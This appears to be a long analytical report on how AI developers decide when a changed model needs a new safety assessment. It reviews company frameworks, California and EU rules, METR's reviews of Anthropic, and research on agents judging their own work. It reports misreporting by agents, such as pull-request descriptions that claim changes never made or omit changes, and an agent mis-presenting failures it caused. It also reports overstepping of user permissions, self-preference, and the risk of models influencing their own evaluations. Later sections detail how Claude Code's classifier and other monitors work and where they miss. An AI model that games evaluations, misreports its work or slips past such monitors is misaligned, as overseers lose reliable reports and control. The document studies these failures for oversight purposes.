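A medical device maker has to get the FDA to accept its change plan, but companies that build general-purpose AI models mostly write their own rules for when a new or altered model needs a fresh safety assessment. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish these rules in safety frameworks, which set out the severe dangers each company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Each company also interprets its own rules and can reword them. California and the European Union have added legal tests, but developers usually apply those themselves too.

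### Three companies' triggers

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 2026) requires a general risk report every three to six months and an extra analysis between reports in two cases. The first is when Anthropic publicly releases a model "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analyzed in public. The second is when Anthropic determines that a model used only inside the company poses risks from automated research or misalignment (an AI system pursuing aims its developer did not intend) that "significantly exceed" those of the models it has already analyzed.

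Under the second trigger, Anthropic has 30 days to publish its analysis, counted from its own determination rather than from the day its staff start using the model. If researchers begin using a model on March 1 and Anthropic makes that determination on April 20, the analysis is due on May 20, after 80 days of use. If Anthropic never makes the determination, the 30 days never begin. A firmer requirement is that the regular reports must cover any internal model that Anthropic uses for "large-scale, fully autonomous research".

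Anthropic's 2024 and 2025 policies were more specific than the current triggers, which contain no numbers. They called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more computation, or after six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning. The second condition resembled the FDA's instruction to add up small changes since the last clearance.

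A member of Anthropic's staff, the Responsible Scaling Officer, makes the judgment calls on how to interpret the policy. That officer and the chief executive approve each risk report, then send it to the board. At least 200 employees see the unredacted version, and staff can report suspected breaches anonymously. Review by an outside organization is required only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version omits information that readers would need to judge the conclusions. Anthropic decides whether a model is highly capable, and its own officers, board or trustees decide whether the omissions matter, so the company's own classifications determine whether outside review is required.

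OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release and agents that substantially advance the capability frontier, including important ones that only its staff use. It also covers updates with an "unexpectedly significant increase in capability" and deployment changes that mean earlier reports no longer reasonably apply. The condition on updates is awkward because it determines which updates need testing, but someone has to test an update to find out whether it meets the condition.

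According to OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of internal safety leaders reviews whether safeguards are sufficient, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. In May, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach.

Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google assesses a new frontier model before its first external release, and reassesses later versions if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better. It compares the results with "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protections. In April 2026 Google DeepMind added "tracked capability levels" in some areas. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis published on Substack, welcomed the addition but criticized the framework for still relying on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

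Most of these triggers respond to a model becoming more capable. The fine-tuning run in the earlier example probably wouldn't set off any of them, because it could make the model less trustworthy without making it noticeably better at anything the companies track.

### What California and the EU add

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning. The law doesn't define "substantially modified", but developers with annual revenue above $500 million must explain in a published framework how they decide that a modification is large enough to require a new report.

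California doesn't require a state official to approve an AI developer's definitions, whereas the nuclear industry needed the NRC's approval for its own. The state attorney general can seek penalties if a large developer violates its own published framework, which gives the company a reason to keep its definitions loose.

A developer that changes a model only for internal use doesn't have to publish a transparency report, but large developers must send the state periodic summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

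Anthropic has a separate compliance framework for SB 53. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, complained that it has no binding provisions on internal deployments. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the framework as necessary for flexibility. OpenAI's equivalent, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, covers models it has released and, in some cases, internal models that might get around human oversight.

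The EU has a numerical test for companies that modify someone else's model. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, such a company takes on a model provider's legal duties for its modification if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the original model took 6×10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 2×10²⁵. A company can check this from its computing logs, but ordinary fine-tuning will almost never reach the threshold. The run at 0.3% of compute would use less than a hundredth of it. Under the guidelines, further training by the original developer counts as part of the same model's life, so the one-third test doesn't apply.

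The EU's code of practice, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all signed, comes closer to a pre-approved class. A developer can do a lighter assessment of a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has gone through the full process. The developer must not foresee any materially different ways for the new model to cause harm, and the new model must score no more than negligibly higher on simple tests of dangerous capability. The developer must also know of no difference in design or behavior that could reasonably be expected to increase the risk. This last condition is the weakest, because it is easier to meet if the developer looks less carefully for differences.

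| Test | Who applies it | What the developer writes down | Who outside can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | The Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive | A risk analysis, public with redactions | A reviewer Anthropic selects, compulsory only in some cases |
| OpenAI's framework | Internal safety leaders, then company leadership | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Evaluators OpenAI invites |
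| Google's framework | Google | A risk assessment | Outside parties, "where required or appropriate" |
| SB 53 | The developer, using its own published criteria | A public transparency report | The California attorney general |
| EU one-third test | The company modifying the model | Documentation of the modification | The EU's AI Office |
| EU code of practice | The developer | Its reasons, in a report to the AI Office | The AI Office |

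### GPT-4.1 and the choice of comparison

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers on April 14, 2025, without a system card, which describes the safety tests a developer ran on a model. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and would not get a separate card. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told TechCrunch that system cards were voluntary but were the industry's main tool for transparency.

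By OpenAI's figures, GPT-4.1 solved 54.6% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, while GPT-4o, the general-purpose model it improved on, solved 33.2%. But o3, which OpenAI released two days later with a system card, solved 69.1%. OpenAI based its case on the comparison with o3. When the company added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT that May, its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, argued that the model introduced no new ways of interacting with a model and did not surpass o3 in intelligence.

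That argument is reasonable if the only worry is what the most capable model could help someone do, since a weaker model adds little to that danger. It is much less convincing for behavior, because a model can be weaker than the company's best and still behave worse than the model it replaces. Within days of GPT-4.1's release, the AI safety researcher Owain Evans reported that it gave misaligned answers more often than GPT-4o after his group fine-tuned both on insecure code.

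Anthropic's current trigger uses a similar comparison. It applies only if a new public model is significantly more capable than every model whose risks Anthropic has already analyzed. If the strongest of those scores 90 on some scale, a smaller model's score could rise from 50 to 85 without setting off the trigger. Under the FDA's rule for devices, the smaller model would be compared with its own predecessor, and the increase would count.

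Under SB 53, a model counts as a frontier model if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations, even if its developer has a stronger model. If GPT-4.1 were released today, its status would depend on that threshold, but OpenAI has not published how many operations its training used.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

In autumn 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, published two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report. In the first, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do much. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic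 left out of the public version also made its monitoring look weaker than outside readers would have thought.

Part of Anthropic's case in its *Risk Report* (2026) is that experience with its earlier models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the new ones. This argument works well for a model that closely resembles its predecessors, but it has the same weakness as the EU's "similarly safe or safer" provision, because the people who trained the new model also judge how close the resemblance is.

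The second dispute was about the threshold in Anthropic's policy for automated research. Anthropic considers it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if it observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate, plausibly in large part because of automation. In the policy's example, the effective scale of training grows 9 times in a normal year, because compute triples and algorithms become three times as efficient. At double the rate, it would grow 81 times (9 × 9) in a year, as much as in two normal years.

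In its public report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and Anthropic wrote there that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Anthropic thought the central estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated that one of the private report's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In the policy's example, that would mean growth of about 76 times in a year, compared with 81 times at a factor of 2.

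In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that they also thought the public wording understated the acceleration. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, nevertheless leaned toward thinking the threshold had not been crossed by July 15.

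METR's own measurements depend heavily on the method. It estimated that Anthropic's scores on a combined benchmark index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with substantial uncertainty. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that other defensible analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. An analyst free to choose the method after seeing the results could therefore put Anthropic on either side of a threshold of two.

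Anthropic's position changed across its filings for a public share offering. The first, on October 26, warned that the company might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On November 2, Anthropic added that this had happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Four days later, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's public findings that Anthropic had already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity and had not seen the unredacted report.

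On November 10 Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, said Anthropic did not believe that model met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. Both statements can be true because the system card assessed a single model, while the later statement concerned the direction of the company's research. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, and the filing doesn't identify the future models or say how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them.

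The distinction matters because the policy requires outside review of reports on "highly capable" models, which it defines as models that Anthropic concludes have crossed this threshold. If the company has crossed it but no current model has, the policy doesn't clearly require a review of the next report. Anthropic has said it is still evaluating the implications.

Anthropic deserves credit for declaring the threshold met while the evidence was still arguable. The declaration also burdens the company less than it would have under the older policy. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the older policy gave the company a reason not to declare that it had reached a threshold, because doing so could have forced very costly protections or even a pause. The current policy sets company plans for each threshold, including better security and monitoring, and treats the more demanding measures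 as recommendations for the whole industry.

### When the model helps produce the evidence

Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 disclosed that staff had used the model extensively, under time pressure, to debug the software used to evaluate it, analyze the results and fix problems. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model could use such work to influence its own evaluations. It did not think its recent models posed this danger yet, but warned that teams working to tight deadlines might accept code changes they did not fully understand.

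A repair that looks harmless could change a model's classification. Suppose a model solves 55 of 100 difficult research tasks, and a score above 50 leads to a full assessment. Some runs hang and delay the whole test, so the model's fix stops every run after two hours. If 15 of the 55 solutions had taken longer than that, the score falls to 40 and the model no longer qualifies for a full assessment. The time limit is a sensible engineering choice, and the person approving it may be thinking only about the runs that hang.

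Since then, the use of AI has extended from the test software to the risk assessment. In the August risk report, the case that Anthropic's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment ends with a section titled "Claude's review of this risk assessment". A model's criticisms could be useful because people can check each one. Its approval would be much less useful without evidence of how accurately AI systems judge their own work.

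Anthropic's policy anticipates that once AI can automate research, models might carry out much of the analysis behind risk assessments. It recommends considering that "much of the key evidence is suspect" because AI systems could have manipulated it. Anthropic also plans to log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for security threats and for concerning behavior by people or AI systems. The agent proposing a change would not have written these logs, though a similar model might read them.

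According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic also gave METR free use of AI models for its outside review, and METR used them mostly for data analysis.

### What embedded evaluators can see

For the October review, METR saw only the internal risk report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part, but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments but did not change their conclusions.

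On October 15 Anthropic announced different terms in *An update on independent evaluators*. Six METR staff would get access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic could require narrow redactions but could not veto their reports. OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

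METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimates how fast Anthropic's models are improving, is the fullest published example of inside access. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and received data on training compute, staffing and the benchmark scores of unreleased models. This let them date a model from when most employees could use it, which outsiders can't do for a model the company never releases.

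Anthropic could still refuse individual requests. Midway through, it dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between improving capabilities and safety work. METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models. Anthropic also redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The reason is plausible because details of how to speed up research would help competitors do the same. But the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgment, unable to examine that evidence itself.

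METR's independence has limits too. It took no payment from Anthropic but disclosed that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies. One team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

These evaluators have so far published findings about whole models, the pace of research and, in one case, a monitoring system. In a three-week exercise inside OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, found vulnerabilities in the system that monitored the company's internal agents as of July 21. OpenAI reported fixing those that affected production, but METR has not verified the fixes. None of this work tested whether a company was right to treat a particular training change as too small to need an assessment.

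Employee-like access might make such a test possible, but the evaluator would also need a specific claim to check. Cotra (2026) worries in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that plans for outsiders to verify and audit companies are advancing faster than the science. Companies rarely make standardized claims about risk that anyone could clearly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control. The claim "This run leaves the reward signal unchanged" is easier to test than most claims about safety, provided the developer has defined "reward signal" and kept the code.

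## How accurately AI systems judge their own actions and work

An agent that writes "this run leaves the reward signal unchanged" is judging its own work. Researchers have tested parts of this kind of judgment by measuring whether models recognize risky actions, whether agents' descriptions of code changes match the code, and how highly models rate their own output. Most of these experiments concern single actions or finished work, so they provide only indirect evidence about how well agents judge training changes.

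### Knowing a risk, spotting it and avoiding it

Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, tested nine language models on 328 recorded runs in which an agent did something risky. In one run, the agent deleted files from a user's nearly full disk without checking whether they mattered. The researchers turned each run into three tests for the models.

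| Test | What the model had to do | Average pass rate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Read a short, general description of the situation and the action, and say whether the action was risky | 99% | 98–100% |
| Identification | Answer the same question about the full record of the run | 78% | 60–88% |
| Execution | Take over the run just before the risky step and choose what to do next | 13% | 5–26% |

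The drop between the first two tests is the one that matters for screening, because a model may agree that changing how a grader's scores are combined alters the reward signal, yet fail to notice that a particular script makes that change.

Part of the drop to 13% comes from stricter marking, since an agent passed the execution test only if an AI judge gave its next steps the top safety score. Every case was risky, so a model that answered "risky" to everything would have scored 100% on the first two tests. The pass rates therefore don't show how often a model would call a safe case risky.

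Tang and colleagues then added a verifier, which examines each proposed action before the agent carries it out and sends back criticism if it finds a risk. They also added an abstractor, which condenses the record into a general description, like those in the knowledge test, before the verifier reads it. In one example, an agent was about to share a user's financial data. The verifier flagged the range of dates when given the raw record, but with the condensed version it flagged that the user had never agreed to send sensitive information.

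Across eight models, the average pass rate on the execution test rose from 14% to 69%. Safety instructions alone raised it to 45%. The verifier was the same model as the agent, so the improvement came from giving the model a different job. The verifier probably wasn't just blocking everything, since the agents' helpfulness scores stayed close to those of agents with safety instructions.

A condensed description can also leave out important details. If the abstractor reduced the fine-tuning example to "the agent tidied some data files and started a small run", the verifier would have no basis for flagging a problem.

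These models date from 2023 to early 2025, so the percentages are out of date. The more capable models were no better at acting on the risks they could spot, but that is weak evidence about models two generations later. The failures look like honest mistakes, because the models had no reason to hide a risk in these tests.

### Whether agents describe their code changes accurately

A pull request is a proposal to merge code changes into a project. Reviewers usually read its title and description before the code. When an agent writes both the code and the description, the description is the closest equivalent in everyday software work to a screening analysis.

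*Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) examined 23,247 pull requests that five coding agents submitted to public projects. Its formula compared each description's length with the amount of code changed, and checked whether the kinds of file it mentioned had changed and whether its wording suited the type of task. The formula flagged 406 descriptions, or 1.7%, as badly mismatched. The rate by agent ranged from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot.

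The true rate of misalignment is probably higher. Two of the researchers labeled 600 pull requests by hand, and the formula found only 55% of those they judged misaligned, though about a quarter of its flags in that sample were wrong. The formula also counted partly accurate descriptions as accurate.

The researchers sorted 432 wholly or partly inaccurate descriptions by type. The most common fault, at 45%, was claiming changes that the agent had not made. Another 19% were boilerplate or unfinished text. Descriptions that left out significant changes, the type closest to under-classification, made up 22%, or about 95 pull requests. This was the most common fault in refactoring, which means reorganizing code without intending to change what it does. That is worrying because a label like "refactoring" can lead reviewers to look less closely.

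A serious omission can involve very little code. The formula would probably have passed the agent's edit to the averaging step, because the change was small and its short description mentioned score files that the script did process.

Reviewers accepted 28% of the pull requests whose descriptions badly mismatched the code, and 80% of the others. This gap overstates how well reviewers caught false descriptions, because more than half of the mismatched pull requests came from Copilot, and reviewers accepted only 3% of those. Across the other four agents, they accepted about 62% of mismatched pull requests and 82% of the rest. Gong and colleagues still found lower acceptance for mismatched pull requests after allowing for the agent and the size of the change, but reviewers accepted many of them.

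Other research is more favorable to agents. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) used language models to measure how closely descriptions matched the code changes in meaning. Agents averaged 0.94 on one measure and 0.83 on another, against 0.93 and 0.78 for people. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) found that agents were better than people at describing individual commits (the separate saved steps within a pull request) but worse at summarizing the whole, which is the skill a screening analysis depends on. Similarity scores are also a lenient test, since "remove outliers from score files" is very similar in meaning to code that does so.

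This evidence doesn't show why a description was wrong. Many claims about changes that were never made may come from agents that wrote the description first and didn't finish the work. As in the fine-tuning example, the text alone doesn't show whether an omission was an honest mistake.

### How models rate their own work

Models often judge other models' output, and they tend to favor text they wrote themselves. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* defines this self-preference as a model scoring its own text higher than other text, relative to human judgments. When the researchers trained models to be better or worse at recognizing their own writing, the preference changed too, which suggests that recognition is part of the cause. The experiment used GPT-4 and older models on summaries of news articles, so it too is mainly of historical interest.

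*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) points out that a model may rate its own work above another's partly because its work is better, which could explain some of these results. To rule that out, a test needs to include work known to be better than the model's.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave models tasks that its own staff do. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six recent models met the group's standard for employees on any task, and that the models preferred their own output to better human work. This is the most recent evidence of self-preference and the hardest to explain away. An agent that overrates its draft can still correctly classify the change as needing approval, but one that is easily satisfied with its first attempt has less reason to reread its screening analysis.

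GPT-6 Astra made an honest error in an earlier round of the same project. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra was evaluating other models and limited the length of their output so tightly that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. The failures were real, but the explanation was wrong, and a reader could find the mistake only by checking the limit that GPT-6 Astra had chosen.

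In a design task, by contrast, the evidence itself was misleading. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* compares renderings of a bathroom by several models and a person. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model it delivered was crude and untextured. Whatever the reason, anyone who judged the work by the picture would have overrated it. The organization built an AI judge that opens the delivered files in real applications, as a client would, but concluded that human judges were still necessary.

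In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents running on Llama 3.3, an open model from 2024, make joint decisions in a game and then divide the credit or blame. How the agents divided it revealed little about how they had adjusted to their partners, and the researchers caution against relying on agents' self-reports for oversight. The result comes from one model in one game.

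### Agents that share the work

Developers increasingly split a task among several agents. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, made up of a project manager and eight coders to whom it assigned work. In one task, the agents built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked them to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost under $1,000 a patient, but it was impossible to do both. The researchers measured how many cases the finished software caught.

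Teams running on Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, built software with a detection rate 59 percentage points lower than software built by a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and no more than about 5 for two less capable models. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of one agent, or even from tests of a team on another task.

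On the sepsis task, agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software on real data, less likely to notice that it missed patients, and less likely to try to fix it if they did notice. Across all the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. The difference shrank to 4 points when the researchers controlled for whether any agent had tested the software, found harm and tried to fix it. They call this pattern diffusion of responsibility. It explained much less of the gap on the news task. The evidence also depends on another Claude model's labels of the agents' behavior, which it assigned from the transcripts after being told how each run had turned out.

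Adding reviewers did not reliably help, even when they were told to consider the safety of the whole system. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with one agent responsible for the result and with authority to change any file.

The fine-tuning example could easily go wrong in this way through an honest omission, without any false statement. One agent edits the averaging step, a second starts the run, and a third writes the screening analysis from the project manager's list of tasks. Each accurately reports its own part, but nobody has asked what the edited scores are for. All the models in the study were Claude models, so other developers' agents might behave differently.

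### Agents that label the risk of their own actions

Some software asks the model to rate the risk of its own actions and uses the rating to decide whether to involve a person. OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, can do this. The model labels each action it proposes as low, medium or high risk, and the user's settings determine which labels make the software stop for confirmation. The label requires almost no extra computation because the model produces it along with the action. It serves the same purpose as the form that the agent filled in for the fine-tuning run.

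*AURA* (Satta Chiris and Mishra, 2025) proposes a more elaborate version. A language model scores an action from 0 to 1 on factors such as privacy and fairness, and the software combines the scores into a weighted average out of 100. Under the paper's sample rule, the software approves actions that score below 30 and refers those above 60 to a person.

Averaging can hide a serious problem. Suppose an action scores 0.1 on nine equally weighted factors and 1.0, the maximum, on a tenth. Its average is 19 out of 100, so the sample rule approves it. The framework also measures how unevenly the risk is spread, and recommends a targeted review when one factor stands out. That second figure would be 54 out of 100 here, but an operator who used only the sample rule would not see it.

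Satta Chiris and Mishra acknowledge that language models alone can't reliably evaluate risk in most contexts. Their system therefore asks a person for help when the model is uncertain. That should catch mistakes the model is unsure about, but a model that has confidently misread "reward signal" wouldn't ask.

### Claude Code's separate classifier

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users to approve each command or file change. In auto mode, software decides instead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers of actions. Actions that can't alter anything, such as reading files, go ahead at once. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead at once, because people can review them later in the project's change history. Everything else, including most commands, goes to a classifier that runs on a separate copy of a Claude model (Sonnet 4.6 at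 the time).

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's commentary or the results its tools returned. Anthropic says it excludes the commentary because the agent could lead the classifier to a bad decision with a persuasive rationalization, such as a claim that the user had implicitly approved something earlier. It excludes tool results because they can contain hostile instructions from a web page or file.

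Testing supported Anthropic's choice to withhold the agent's commentary and the tool results from the classifier. With both included, the classifier did worse on a set of real cases in which the agent had overstepped. Anthropic describes adding the two together, so it is unclear how much harm the commentary did alone. Removing the user's messages as well let even fewer dangerous actions through, but the classifier then blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

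Withholding information from the classifier makes some actions harder to judge. For example, if the agent cancels a computing job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the right job or guessed.

The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans toward blocking. The second reasons more carefully about whatever the first flagged.

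| Test set | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic staff's agents | Wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real cases of overstepping | Wrongly allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Wrongly allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

With only 52 cases, the true miss rate behind the 17% could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterward, so they exclude oversteps that nobody noticed, which may be the hardest to recognize.

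In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but misjudged whether the user's permission covered the action. For example, a user might say "clean up the PR" and the agent would overwrite the project's shared history, which the user had not mentioned. Deciding whether a permission covers an action takes the same kind of judgment as deciding whether a change falls inside a pre-approved class. The classifier made these errors even though it did not see the agent's arguments, which could have misled it.

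Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares auto mode with human approval. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, and only about 5% of the time if they had already answered 50 or more requests. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than most users, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result. But the gap is too large for those reasons to explain all of it.

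The evaluation group Apollo Research also attacked the system with artificial cases. After Anthropic made changes in response, the miss rate on those cases fell from 12% to 7%. The main change gave the classifier more facts about the surroundings that did not depend on the agent's account, such as whether a code repository was public and whether it held unsaved work.

Auto mode also checks work that one agent hands to another. The first agent's instructions look like a user's to the second agent, so everything appears authorized. The classifier examines the task when the first agent delegates it, while the original user's request is still available for comparison.

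Anthropic tuned the classifier to catch honest mistakes and overeager helpfulness. When it published the design, it said it did not see agents pursuing their own goals. The error rates therefore describe agents that overstep while trying to help, and would be a poor guide to an agent that deliberately disguised its actions.

### From single actions to training changes

Auto mode would probably let the fine-tuning run through. The edit to the averaging step changes a file inside the project, so it goes ahead without reaching the classifier. The classifier does check the command that starts the run, and it can consider code the agent wrote earlier. But its standard rules concern things like destroying data, leaking secrets and weakening security, and a new way of averaging scores is none of these. The developer could add a rule against starting any run that alters the reward signal, but the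 classifier would then have to apply the same ambiguous phrase as the agent, with less information about what the averaging script feeds into.

Dangerous commands are easier to classify than training changes because much of the danger is visible in the command itself, as when it deletes a database. A training change such as dropping the lowest of five scores looks like routine arithmetic, but its effect depends on code elsewhere and on thousands of later training steps. Mistakes with commands are also easier to collect, since someone usually notices a missing database within hours. A developer might never learn that one edit made a model slightly more prone to inventing references, so it would struggle to assemble even 52 confirmed cases for a test.

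For these reasons, the published error rates shouldn't be applied to training changes. If they did apply, a classifier checking a developer's 1,000 small runs, 10 of them outside the class, would miss about two of the 10 and hold up about four harmless runs. A classifier that is worse at judging scope than at spotting danger would probably miss more of the 10.

The designs of these experiments apply to training changes better than their numerical results do. Tang and colleagues got much safer behavior from the same model by having it check an action separately from choosing one, and Anthropic got better decisions by removing the agent's commentary and adding independent facts. A developer could try both methods by giving a separate classifier the edited code, a map of what each file feeds into and the text of the standing approval, but not the agent's screening analysis. The agent's reasons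 for the edit would help a reviewer decide whether it was a good idea, but the classifier wouldn't need them to work out whether the final score had changed.

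## Why a proposer calls a change minor

The best-known misclassifications in the nuclear and medical cases, Edison's omissions at San Onofre and Olympus's decision to sell its sealed scope without clearance, both meant less scrutiny for the company that made them. Errors in this direction are better known partly because nobody investigates a company for requesting approval it didn't need. But a proposer that benefits from one answer is also more likely to reach it. It may cheat, or it may stop checking once that answer looks plausible.

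### When under-classification pays

Suppose a change needs approval and the proposer is tempted to call it minor. On average, doing so saves money when:

cost of asking > chance of inspection × chance that an inspection finds the fault × penalty

In this invented example, asking for approval delays a change by 30 days, and each day costs the proposer $100,000, for a total of $3 million. The approver inspects 5% of the changes that proposers screen out, and an inspection finds half of the faults. A wrongly screened-out change therefore has a 2.5% chance of discovery, so the penalty must exceed $120 million ($3 million ÷ 0.025) for asking to be cheaper.

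| Variation on the example | Penalty needed to make asking cheaper |
|---|---|
| None | $120 million |
| The approver answers in 3 days instead of 30 | $12 million |
| The approver inspects 50% of changes instead of 5% | $12 million |
| The approver inspects 0.5%, about the share of screened-out changes that inspectors read at San Onofre | $1.2 billion |
| The proposer under-classifies 100 changes, and discovering one leads to a recheck that finds the rest | About $3.3 million per change |

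Responding ten times faster does as much good as inspecting ten times as many changes, and may well take fewer resources. The value in the last row is so low because there is about a 92% chance that at least one of the 100 changes is discovered.

The formula leaves out some costs on each side. Asking can end in a refusal or a redesign, which may cost far more than the delay. Not asking can end in an accident that exposes a fault no inspector looked for. If the change had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an accident that cost the proposer $2 billion, the expected cost of not asking would rise by $2 million, and a penalty of $40 million would be enough. But a company that wrongly thinks its change is harmless counts that risk as zero, so fear of accidents does little to restrain the proposers who most need a review.

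Few engineers ever do this calculation. The incentive usually reaches them as a deadline, a promise to a customer or the prospect of blame.

### How Boeing described MCAS

Boeing began developing the 737 MAX in 2011 as an updated version of an existing airliner, with larger and more efficient engines. The engines sat higher and further forward than on earlier 737s, which tended to push the nose up in some maneuvers. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer on the tail. On each of two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, faulty readings from a single sensor repeatedly activated MCAS. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

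*Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight* (Gates, 2021) reports an inspector general's finding that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) relied on manufacturers to say which changes from earlier models were significant. Boeing did not identify MCAS as significant, so the FAA did not focus on it. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 47 staff, while a 1,500-person unit inside Boeing did most of the certification work on the FAA's behalf.

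Boeing's reasons for describing MCAS as an addition to an existing system are unusually well documented. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, traces them to a meeting in May 2013. An entry in Boeing's compliance database noted that "every new buzzword represents a company and airline cost" through changed manuals and training. According to an email summarizing the meeting, if Boeing emphasized that MCAS was a new function, "there may be greater certification and training impact". The team decided to keep the name MCAS internally but describe the software to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, which also adjusted the stabilizer. It checked the plan with a Boeing employee who was authorized to do certification work for the FAA and should have put the FAA's interests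 first, and the employee agreed to it.

Boeing maintains that it never hid MCAS, and that its staff repeatedly told the FAA about the software by name and called it new. The committee accepted that Boeing had disclosed MCAS and that the Speed Trim label was technically accurate. The label was therefore slanted but true, much like the heading "data preprocessing" in the fine-tuning example, except that Boeing's employees wrote down why they chose the label.

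### The money behind the label

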